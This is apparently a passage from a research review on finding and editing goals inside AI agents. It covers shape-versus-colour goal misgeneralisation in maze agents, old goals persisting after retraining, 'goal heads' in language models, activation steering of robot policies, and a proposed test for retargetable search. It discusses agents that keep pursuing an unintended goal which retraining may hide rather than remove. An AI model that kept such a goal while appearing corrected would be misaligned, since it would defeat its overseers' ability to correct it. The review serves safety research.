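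Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. In Hubinger and colleagues' imagined maze, where every door in training was red, agents like these would probably go to a blue door rather than to a red object of another shape. That may not hold for other kinds of network, since these agents used convolutional networks, in which earlier research had found the same preference for shape.

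Agents also still valued features of their first object after being retrained on a second object that lacked them. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more, and learned to value the second object's shape much less than it otherwise would have. The order of the two training stages could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing. If an owner retrains an agent to correct its goal, good performance on the new goal doesn't show that the old one is gone.

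Brown and Young also model how such preferences develop, using a few hidden quantities that change during simulated training. These quantities predict behaviour well, but Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks, so an engineer can't yet edit them.

### Policies that take their goal as an input

All the agents in the previous three sections acquired the task they were rewarded for through training. Few researchers have studied the internals of policies that take the goal as a separate input, although these would be the natural place to look for a retargetable search. Most of the recent work concerns language models and robots.

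In Arghal and colleagues' experiment on a language model in text mazes, the model's move changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, though they tried only three layers individually. When the replacement came from a maze with the same best move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the procedure did not simply confuse the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines smaller components, the *attention heads* that carry information between tokens. It identifies "goal heads" by transplanting heads' output from one prompt to another. It also separately transplants what a head looks for and what it finds, to steer the model towards a chosen subgoal and to study how the model selects the next one.

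In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), the instruction is to pick up a banana, and the researchers try to redirect the robot's arm to an apple from inside the network. They change the model's representation of which object is the target, where that object is in the image, or where it is in space. The test counts as a success if the predicted movement ends nearer to where it would have ended had they replaced the full activation. This measures only one chunk of movement, so it can't show whether the robot would complete the new task. *RoboIRS* (2026) also steers robot policies, but towards activity typical of successful attempts. Its purpose is to restore performance in altered conditions, not to change the goal.

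*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that an added vector can change a model's answer without recreating any state that the model would compute by itself. So an engineer might redirect a robot with such an edit without having found its goal.

To apply Bush and colleagues' procedure to a goal-conditioned policy, researchers would have to probe for something the input doesn't contain, such as the waypoints c1 and e3 on a walk from a1 to e5. The goal is already in the input, so decoding it from the network's activity wouldn't be evidence of search. If replacing c1 with a3 in that activity sent the agent the other way round to e5, the network would be using a plan. If replacing e5 with a5 at one place inside the network then produced new waypoints that led to a5, without any change to the input or the weights, there would be good reason to call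 it a retargetable search.
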